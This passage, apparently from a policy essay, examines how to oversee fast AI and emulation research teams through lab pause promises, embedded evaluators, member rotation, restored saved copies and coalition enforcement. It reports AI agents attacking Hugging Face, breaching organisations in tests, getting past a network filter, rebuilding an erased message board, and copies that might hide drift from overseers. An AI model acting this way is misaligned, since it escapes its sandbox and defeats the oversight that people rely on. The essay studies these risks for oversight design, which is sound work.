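A trigger that depends on the developer's own beliefs is weaker still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe it could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice this and then stop. In an accelerated team, drift could change the belief that is supposed to trigger the stop.

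Terms of withdrawal need similar care. A notice period that lasts 90 days for the public gives a team at *s* = 100 nearly 25 years of working time, so the team should have to stop work during that period. In the running example, a 60-day standstill would last longer than all four promised stops combined, which take 56 days, so the team would gain nothing by withdrawing. Somebody else must be able to enforce the standstill, or the team could ignore it.

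A check-in promise is of little use if the team can amend it whenever it likes. A safer rule would let the team tighten the promise at once but loosen it only after the next check-in and with the overseer's consent. Requiring a majority vote of the members offers little protection in a team of emulations, because one faction could win by copying itself.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short test for whether outsiders can check a commitment. The commitment must name a person who answers for the decision, give a date, contain a number that someone else can measure, and include a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation. A developer that has never tested its stop should admit that.

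### Anthropic's pause promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, on 19 September 2023. The policy set out the precautions required at each level of dangerous capability. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote in the original version that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

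The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it loosened the check-ins. Anthropic extended the interval between assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing. It also stopped specifying its tests beforehand, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict. Researchers would instead argue that a model was still far from the dangerous levels. These reasons are sensible, but the changes gave Anthropic more freedom to decide when its promise applied.

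Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the unconditional promise after 889 days. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't commit to following the recommendations alone. The remaining promises to delay depend on competitors:

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
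| --- | --- |
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

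None of these covers the case where a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a team will most want to break its promise.

A useful definition of "highly capable" for accelerated teams is that the model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. That sounds close to the threshold, but the two comparisons may use different baselines.

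Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but wanted to prepare for it. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Gan's model is somewhat more favorable to lone restraint, since one lab that nearly stops achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

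*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic, defends the change by arguing that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In a reply to the post, a critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding in this way.

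Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider laboratories' safety commitments worthless. Anthropic's defence is right about the policy's text, but the employees' assurances were also promises. People relied on those assurances, which the employees had no power to enforce.

The amendment rules were weak from the overseer's point of view. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) followed on 2 April, and the company had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. A public that reads each version carefully might still have been discussing version 3.0 by then. At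 *s* = 100, the 134 days between versions 3.0 and 3.4 would be nearly 37 years for the team.

### OpenAI's exit for a reckless rival

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

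The last condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it lets the most reckless developer determine how far standards can fall. OpenAI also makes all the necessary judgements itself.

OpenAI needs evidence that a rival is reckless before it can relax its ordinary requirements, so they stay in force when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only when it has evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are careful. Rivals hide what they are doing, so the evidence will often be unclear, and in those cases OpenAI's wording is stronger. This advantage may not last, because Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

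### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work between July and September 2026. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Pause | What preceded it | Length | What the company did next | What rivals did around then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning of its latest models for deployment | The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Two weeks | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September | xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August |
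| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Concern about the attack and the models' hacking ability | Until 28 August | Restarted the run | DeepSeek released a test model on 21 August |
| Anthropic: outside tests of hacking ability and riskier training environments | Its July disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September | OpenAI restarted its run and released Astra |
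| OpenAI: all other training, testing and use with software tools, for its most capable models | On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot | No fixed end | Shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |

The Press Trust of India says the network filter incident triggered the last pause, while the Associated Press links that pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

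These pauses are encouraging because they show that companies in a close race will stop some work at short notice. But all four followed an incident or a warning rather than a scheduled date, and each company made its own decision about when it was safe to continue. It is hard to tell from the rivals' releases whether anyone sped up to take advantage, because most of the work on those models happened before the pauses.

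### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Amodei proposed first putting outside evaluators in every leading company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Its evaluators would have ongoing, employee-like access to check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

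Anthropic announced 33 days later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun work. OpenAI took 65 days to announce agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator | Size or length | Limits on access | Control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
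| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Staff need OpenAI's approval for substantive conversations; no internal chat | OpenAI can ask for redactions; what staff say needs its confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Transluce will share its conclusions with the public |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's access at Anthropic as roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. This gives outsiders a specific standard for judging whether access is "employee-like". METR can also publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides. Both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but Anthropic became more flexible during the negotiations.

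OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that real employees can talk to their colleagues and read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

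The work with METR covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself calls the scope less extensive than METR proposed. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, likens to contract work. He welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors. He thinks OpenAI may well be meeting its obligations under the White House Accord, but that it is not meeting Altman's pledge.

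Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one useful concession, which is that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

These evaluators can detect a broken promise more easily than outsiders can, but they can't stop the work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may achieve little if their findings don't affect the developer's decisions. They may also struggle to keep up, since an accelerated team would produce far more to read than today's teams do. When METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators,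 said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

### Fourteen days and a delayed training run

In November 2026, Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research into making future models more capable. This promise closely resembles a check-in. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that people will have that time to study the new model, and that security and safety research can continue if the company judges the model safe to use internally.

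The promise has a number and a clear starting point, but Anthropic calls it an experiment and can end it. The promised wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026) finds it hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that Claude needs six more generations to reach the capabilities that worry him, in which case the waits would add only 84 days.

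Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides which work counts as capability research. The 14 days would restrain anyone only if an embedded evaluator could see what the new model is doing and had the right to report a breach publicly.

Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that it will wait longer if the improvements are inadequate. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders had not seen the original November date and cannot check when training starts.

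However, there is some independent reason to believe in the delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. This is an example of Schelling's "right to be sued". A laboratory could make its check-in promises more credible by putting them in similar documents. Investors could sue over a false statement, but they might not hold the company to such a promise, since they would probably be glad if it went faster than planned.

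### Why some promises lasted

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but largely kept its promise on evaluators. OpenAI has partly kept the same promise on evaluators. One explanation is that an open-ended pause could use up a company's whole lead, while a team of six evaluators hardly slows it. It may also matter that journalists and rivals can easily see whether evaluators have arrived. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the week of the announcement.

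Three cases are too few to show which explanation is right. If a coin toss decided whether each promise had some feature, that feature would still separate the dropped promise from the other two a quarter of the time. Anyone who tried eight such features could expect about two to fit by chance.

Age is another possible explanation. The pause promise lasted 29 months, and the promises on evaluators are less than three months old. Anthropic's promise has not yet been tested by an evaluator who wants to publish something severely damaging. Rosenbacke and colleagues studied fifty older mechanisms, such as referees and second signatures, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging for small first steps, but the study covered only mechanisms that people remember, so it can't show how many similar ones were abandoned.

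Companies also hold back without having promised to. Amodei writes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months. If so, one of the company's biggest sacrifices began in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause. So a broken promise is poor evidence that a developer will never slow down. But an overseer can't plan around restraint that depends on the developer's judgement at the time, especially if that judgement may drift.

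### Check-ins when the rival promises nothing

Reports and evaluators barely shorten a team's lead, so the team can promise both regardless of what its rival does. A report without a stop gives the overseer little control, though. At *s* = 100, each monthly report would cover more than eight subjective years of finished work. Stops give much more control, but each one shortens the team's lead.

A rival will believe a promise more readily if an outsider controls access or watches the work. METR now has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it might eventually be able to confirm to each company that the other is keeping its promises, without revealing technical secrets. For now, its access to the two companies is too unequal for that. Short pilots also leave gaps between visits, during which a fast team could do years of work.

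If the rival refuses to promise anything, the team should keep its reports, evaluators and outside key holders, and limit the number of stops. It could promise only stops that would each leave it at least 14 days ahead. In the running example, that means three stops instead of four and a final lead of 18 days. The overseer gives up one review, but it is the one the team would have been most tempted to skip.

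An outside body, not the team, should estimate the lead and decide whether this exit applies. A team that wants to continue has an incentive to exaggerate its rival's progress, and at *s* = 100 it could spend a subjective year preparing its case in less than four calendar days. The promise should remain in force until the outside body has decided.

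## Rotating members back to normal speed and restoring saved copies

A team can keep every promise about caps, stops and reports and still drift, because the same minds spend decades in one another's company. Rotation limits how long any one mind stays there. It can take three forms:

- Retirement: a member works a fixed tour and then returns to normal speed for good.
- Home leave: a member returns to normal speed for a while and later rejoins the team.
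- Restoring: the people who run the hardware stop an emulation after a fixed time and start a saved copy from before it drifted.

AI agents have no earlier life at normal speed to return to, so only restoring makes much sense for them.

### Retirement after one tour

At *s* = 100, a tour of two subjective years lasts 7.3 calendar days. If a newcomer needs half a subjective year to learn the work, the team loses a quarter of its capacity. In a team of 50, somebody leaves every three and a half hours. Longer tours cost less, as these figures show for a team with a 60-day lead over an equally fast rival that doesn't rotate:

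| Length of tour (subjective) | Length of tour (calendar) | Capacity lost to learning | Recruits a year for a team of 50 | How long the lead lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 7.3 days | 25% | 2,500 | 240 days |
| 5 years | 18 days | 10% | 1,000 | 600 days |
| 10 years | 37 days | 5% | 500 | 1,200 days |
| 20 years | 73 days | 2.5% | 250 | 2,400 days |

Finding recruits may be harder than accepting the loss of speed. Each recruit must have the right expertise and agree to a brain scan. With two-year tours, a field with 500 experts would run out of recruits in 73 days.

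Retired emulations also need hardware to run on. If cost rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson argues, an emulation at normal speed costs a hundredth as much as a working member, so a year's 2,500 retirees would cost half as much to run as the team. Memory is a bigger problem because an emulation needs about the same amount at any speed, so the retirees would need 50 times as much as the team.

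Retirement limits each member's drift, but a team's opinions can outlast its members, because newcomers learn from the people already there. Suppose that members drift by a fixed amount each subjective year, and that newcomers adopt a share *a* of the team's average drift when they arrive. With tours of *T* years, the average settles at

*T* / (2 × (1 − *a*)) years' worth of drift

With two-year tours, the team's drift is limited to one year's worth if newcomers adopt none of it, and ten years' worth if they adopt 90%. If they adopt all of it, rotation does not limit drift. Newcomers should therefore study the evidence and write down their own conclusions before they meet the team.

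### Home leave at high speed

A member who spends 30 calendar days at normal speed comes back 8.2 subjective years out of date. If catching up takes a month for each year of missed work, it uses a third of the member's next two-year tour. Members would also be away for 30 days out of every 37, so a team with 50 places would need about 255 members. At high speeds, therefore, few members who rotate out would return, because few would be worth retraining after a month away.

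At *s* = 10, a member who takes the same month of leave misses only ten months of work, and a two-year tour lasts 73 days in normal time, so home leave is practical for a moderately fast team. At *s* = 100, cutting the leave to 7 hours would limit the loss to a subjective month, but 7 hours at normal speed leaves time for little more than dinner with old friends. Members could instead stay at full speed and spend the month reading letters and watching films from home, but they couldn't have a conversation with anyone there.

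Taking this leave during mandated stops would avoid the problem. While the team waits 14 days for the overseer's decision, its members could live at normal speed among the public. None of them would fall behind, because no work takes place, and the leave would not reduce the team's lead any more than the stop already does. They would also be running at the right speed to answer the reviewers' questions.

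### Officials, auditors and diplomats

Governments rotate officials partly to prevent bribery. *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004) tests the idea in a laboratory, and Abbink's working paper *Staff Rotation* (1999) gives the details. Students played firms and public officials for 30 rounds. An honest decision earned the firm and the official 36 "talers" each. A manipulated decision earned the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 from each of 16 other participants. Before the decision, the firm could offer a bribe of up to 9 talers, which tripled in value if the official accepted it. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

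Eighteen pairs stayed together throughout, while another 54 students changed partners at random every round. Changing partners cut the average bribe offered from 2.93 to 1.65 talers and the share of manipulated decisions from 43.3% to 14.3%.

Later experiments confirm the effect on officials more clearly than the effect on firms. Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019) found that as many firms offered bribes with rotation as without it, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that rotation made officials less corrupt in both countries, and that German firms also offered bribes less often.

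These results apply better to the overseer's reviewers than to the research team, because bribery depends on two people who expect to deal with each other again, and a whole team can drift without anyone making a bargain. A reviewer who serves for one calendar year gives a team at *s* = 100 a century of its own time to learn how to win that reviewer over. Rotating the reviewers does not reduce the lead if their replacements are ready. The experiments are a poor guide to how much rotating researchers would set a team back, because Abbink's officials had nothing to learn when they changed partners.

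Auditors are a closer comparison. Supporters of rotation worry that a long relationship with a client affects an auditor's mindset, as Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey explain in *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*. Since 2002, American law has required a new partner to take charge of a company's audit after five years, although the audit firm can stay.

The evidence on whether rotating audit partners helps is mixed. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes two American studies that found no significant decline in audit quality over a partner's five years with a client, and little or no benefit from bringing in a new partner. One of them found some evidence that quality falls when a new partner takes over, perhaps because the newcomer knows the client less well. But Lennox, Wu and Zhang found that rotating partners significantly improved audits in mainland China, according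 to Accounting and Business (2018). Auditors there corrected the accounts in three-quarters of cases just before or after a change of partner. Partners may well take more care when a successor is about to see their files.

Replacing one person may also be too little. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) reports that Singer and Zhang, who studied American audits, doubt that changing the partner is an adequate substitute for changing the firm. That would make sense if the new partner picks up the habits of colleagues who stay. However, *Mandatory Audit Rotation*, an international study, finds that although audit markets improve on average under rotation rules, quality is lower in the year before and the year after a change of firm. It suggests detailed handover files and a second reviewer in the first year, both of which an accelerated team could use.

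The American findings suggest that two-year tours may be shorter than necessary, since audit partners got no worse over five years. But auditors go home every evening to people outside the firm, and five subjective years in a closed team could change someone far more than five years of auditing.

Governments have long worried that diplomats who live abroad for years will lose touch with home. In the U.S. Code, *22 USC 4083* requires the secretary of state to order diplomats home on leave as soon as possible after three years of continuous service abroad. Another section of the code, in *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires the secretary to try to post them at home at least once every 15 years. The purpose of the leave, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Home Leave* (2000), is "reorientation and re-exposure" in the United States.

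Moving diplomats around is expensive. *What State Should Bring to the Table*, published by the American diplomats' association (AFSA), describes an officer who spent a year learning Hungarian for a three-year posting in Budapest. Training would have taken a quarter of the four years in total, the same share as in the two-year tours above. He stayed an extra year, which made the training better value.

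*Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy* (Malis, 2021) measured the effect of changing American ambassadors between 1960 and 2014. In a year with a change, American exports to the host country were 2.3% lower after allowing for other influences. The chance of a dispute involving a threat, display or use of military force was 0.9 percentage points higher, a large increase given that only about 1% of other years had one. Ambassadors sometimes leave because relations are already bad, so Malis also looked only at changes that the usual three-year rotation would predict. By that method, exports fell by 10% and the risk of a dispute rose by 2.2 percentage points.

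Malis thinks this happens because stand-ins, newcomers and ambassadors about to leave have less influence in Washington. If so, much of the damage comes from the gap between one ambassador and the next. An accelerated team could avoid the gap by starting each successor half a subjective year early. The overlap would last less than two calendar days at *s* = 100, but with two-year tours the team would need hardware for a quarter more members.

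Malis also notes that ambassadors tend to want good relations with their host country more than other officials do. The job may cause this, or the diplomatic service may attract and train people who think that way. If selection is the cause, rotation won't change it, just as rotation wouldn't change the outlook of a research team that recruits only people who already share it.

Home leave works better for diplomats than it would for a fast team. A diplomat who returns after three years abroad can learn what has changed at home. A team member who has worked for three subjective years at *s* = 100 has missed only 11 days. The member has changed while the public has stayed much the same, so reading the news would hardly help.

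Competition puts pressure on rotation even among diplomats, because people build specialised knowledge and networks by staying in one post. CIPS's *Competitive Expertise and Future Diplomacy* (2022) reports that several foreign ministries now question whether diplomats should be generalists, because a more competitive world demands such knowledge and networks.

### Shulman's case for saved copies

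Shulman argues that emulations could have steadier loyalties than any human staff. Operators would save a copy and examine its loyalties through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. They could then start as many copies as they needed. Each would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience could change its values, and a fresh copy would replace it.

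The same practice could make the team more productive, because operators could give each short task to a copy saved when it was freshest. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, the operators would let a copy learn what it needed to know, then save it again.

Competition might therefore encourage teams to restore saved copies, even though it discourages them from retiring members. If restoring copies raised a team's output by 10%, the team would gain a day's work every ten days on an equally fast rival that didn't restore them, so nobody would have to force it to comply.

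But the two benefits call for different copies. An overseer who wants to prevent drift needs an old copy, while a team that wants to work faster needs a recent one that already knows the research. If a team restores its members every hour but makes a new save each week, they will always be fresh but will drift almost as fast as if they were never restored. Competition favours this arrangement, even though it does little for the public.

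Keeping the old copy gets more expensive as the project grows. Suppose operators restore each member from the original save after every two subjective years, and a restored copy needs a month to catch up on each year of earlier work. After *n* tours, the team has done

24 × (1 − (11/12)^*n*) years of work

After eight tours, which take 58 calendar days at *s* = 100, a copy spends half of its next tour catching up. The total work approaches but never exceeds 24 years' worth, because at that point a copy would need its whole tour to read what its predecessors wrote. If fresher minds brought no gain, the team in the running example would lose its 60-day lead after about 128 days.

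A compromise is to approve a new saved copy every five tours. The team then does about 8.5 years of work in every 10. Each new copy starts from the old one at the beginning of the fifth tour, so it has lived through only two more years, and its personal experience grows a fifth as fast as the project. But it has still read everything its predecessors wrote, so its opinions can drift through the notes. Those notes may also be hard to control. When OpenAI erased its agents' message board, the agents replaced it.

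### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson replied that Shulman underestimates the drawbacks of shared values. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them in different ways, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Operators who use only short-lived copies of a single mind could lose a great deal of innovation.

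Hanson also doubts that operators can keep an emulation's values fixed while the rest of its mind adapts. Values may not sit in a separate part of the mind, and finding and removing differences in values could take a lot of work. Evolution and culture have already made people fairly loyal to small teams, so pushing that loyalty further might make them less mentally agile. He points out that values tend to be more unified in one organism's brain than in a family or species, and in a team or firm than in a nation, which suggests that values get harder to share as groups grow.

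He thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits at lower cost. Before its creation, an emulation could agree to start with certain resources and to end its life when it can no longer pay its running costs. Such deals would require some selection for people who accept them peacefully, but much less than a superorganism would (Shulman's term for a group of emulations whose members accept deletion to serve the group's aims).

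Hanson's argument about size is a good reason to doubt that superorganisms will take over whole societies. It is a weaker objection to restoring a research team of 50, because he accepts that shared values work at that scale. He even expects workers who do similar tasks to be copies of one highly trained emulation. The loss of innovation is a more serious problem for a research team, because its job is to produce new ideas. Retired members don't need to merge their memories with anyone else's, but they take their unwritten knowledge with them too.

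Contracts can't replace loyalty here, either. A contract can set when an emulation must stop, but the overseer also wants to know whether the emulation's judgement has changed before then, which the emulation itself may not know.

### Who chooses the saved copy?

A restored copy is loyal to whatever the saved person was loyal to, so whoever chooses the saved copy has great power over the team. Shulman acknowledges that an army, police force and bureaucracy of restored copies could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime. A laboratory that chose its own saved copies could make its researchers permanently loyal to itself. The overseer should therefore choose the copies, keep them outside the team's control and publish the reasons for each choice.

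Copies of one person would also share that person's blind spots. If one of them concludes after 18 months that the overseer is a nuisance, the next will probably conclude the same. Restoring a saved copy delays this change of mind but doesn't remove its cause.

But that predictability could help an overseer tell discovery from drift. A copy saved before the project could study the evidence without meeting the team and report whether it agrees. At *s* = 100, half a subjective year of study takes less than two calendar days. If the copy disagrees, the team may have drifted. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the copy shares the original's biases and the team may have spent years perfecting its argument. The overseer should also consult copies of people who never joined the team.

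A team that expects to be restored may also judge danger differently from the public. Shulman imagines a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own people in retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but members of a superorganism might regard it as no worse than the deletions they accept every day, because copies could soon replace the dead. Researchers with that attitude could accept an experiment that the public, which has no saved copies, would refuse.

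### The ethics of deletion

Deleting an emulation destroys a mind with memories, friendships and plans. If that is a kind of killing, restoring a team of 50 after every two-year tour would kill 2,500 minds a calendar year at *s* = 100. Restoring them every subjective hour, as in Shulman's productivity argument, would kill almost 44 million.

Shulman answers that many people may not see deletion as death. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection between a person now and someone later, such as through memory and character, rather than personal identity. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman adds that even someone who thinks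 deletion is death might accept it for a cause, as a soldier does, especially if other copies can carry on their projects.

The machine in the survey preserves every memory up to the moment of copying, but a restored copy loses everything since the save. Shulman compares that loss to waking up with no memory of a night of carousing. The comparison works for an hour or an evening, but after two years the deleted mind may have made discoveries and friends that the saved copy knows nothing about. On Parfit's view, the connection between the two minds weakens as more is lost, so the moral objection to restoring a saved copy is weakest for very short tours, which are also the least useful for research.

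Consent is difficult for the same reason. The saved version of the person agreed to deletion, but two years later the copy may have changed its mind. A copy that fears deletion has reason to hide how much it has changed, or to leave notes that turn its successors against the arrangement. Operators could choose only people who are unusually relaxed about deletion, but such a team would already differ from its public on the first day.

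Instead of deleting a member, operators could restore a fresh copy to the team and let the old one retire at normal speed, which removes most of the moral objection. Running the old copy would cost a hundredth as much as before, although it would still need a great deal of memory. The overseer would also gain witnesses who have lived in the team and no longer depend on it. Storing the old copy without running it would be cheaper and would let operators reverse a mistake, but if nobody ever restarts the copy, it is hardly better off than if they had deleted it.

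### Rotation in a race

For the team in the running example, with two-year tours and a rival that never rotates, the designs compare as follows:

| | Effect on the 60-day lead | What an inspector has to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retirement | Gone in 240 days | Who is on the team, and how long each member has run |
| Home leave of 30 days | Gone in about 175 days, or no extra loss if members take leave during stops | The same, and where absent members are |
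| Restoring the original save | May grow at first, but gone in about 128 days if fresher minds bring no gain | Which copy starts, and what notes it receives |

All of these losses recur for as long as the team rotates. They come on top of the time that any stops take.

Restoring saved copies is probably the easiest for a rival to verify. Software can compute a short fingerprint from a saved file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint, so inspectors could confirm that the copy starting today is the approved one without learning anything about its research. They would still need to look for hidden copies and secret notes. Retirement is harder to check, because a team could claim that a veteran is a newcomer, or send one copy home and keep another at work.

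If the rival refuses to rotate its members, the team's public still gains from rotation, because the team's own researchers drift less. Rotation is therefore more useful than a speed cap to a team acting alone, as long as that team stays ahead. Rotation does not reduce drift in the rival's team, which will have a growing advantage from experience.

A team under pressure should lengthen its tours before abandoning them. Moving from two-year to ten-year tours reduces the lead it loses from 15 days in every 60 to 3 days, and a ten-year limit still prevents members from spending a subjective century with the team.

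## Enforcing the rules through a dominant coalition

A team that slows down loses ground to rivals that do not have to. A coalition could change this if it controlled enough chips, money and military force to stop any team that broke the rules, including teams that had never agreed to them.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines the extreme case, a singleton, as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship. A coalition that governs fast research could have narrower powers, leaving taxes, schools and borders to its members. But it would have to win every dispute about that research, and its powers may be hard to keep narrow if the research determines who is strongest.

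### Inspectors who forget what they saw

An inspector with enough access to a laboratory to notice a breach may also be able to steal its work. Shulman suggests a way to avoid this for two states that distrust each other and whose officials are emulations. Each state contributes copies of its own people to a joint inspection team. The team runs inside a program whose code anyone can read, which protects its members from tampering, and all of them examine the same sensor feeds. Each member also has a separate way to alert the outside world, so one state's copies can't silence the other's.

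Two more rules protect secrets. The team may send only short, public messages, which leave little room for a hidden code. Operators also regularly restore its members to their saved states, so they forget what they learned at each site.

If the team may send only the word "compliant" or "breach", once a day at a fixed time, it can reveal at most 365 bits of information a year. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, and leaking it would take about 250 years even at 1,000 bits a second. But some valuable secrets are very short. For example, an inspector could use a single false alarm to tell their own government that a certain method works. Both states should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to look again, not as proof of a breach.

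Inspectors at *s* = 100 could do 14 days of human work in under three and a half hours. But a team that remembers nothing from earlier visits can't notice slow changes between them, so it would need a record that stays at the site and that both states have approved.

### What Plan A proposes

Without emulations, a coalition would have to rely on ordinary inspectors, devices in data centres and AI monitors. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes such a coalition year by year, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence (AI that is better than the best people at everything) from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it long enough for the world to prepare.

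*Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains the sequence:

- The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and find the existing ones.
- They move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work.
- From the early 2030s, both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate.
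- In the mid-2030s, they hold it at the level of top human experts and use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Plan A therefore keeps accelerated research teams and tries to contain them. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, imagines a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. They would work in sealed data centres while AIs from other companies and countries watched them and reported anything suspicious to people. This arrangement resembles Shulman's joint team, except that the monitors remember what they see.

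The paper puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### Who has to belong

A coalition must include, or be able to stop, everyone who could build a fast team. At present, that mostly means whoever controls advanced chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design them, and only a few factories can make them. *Introducing Plan A* points out that these companies and factories are all in the United States, China or countries closely tied to one of them. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, making about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each.

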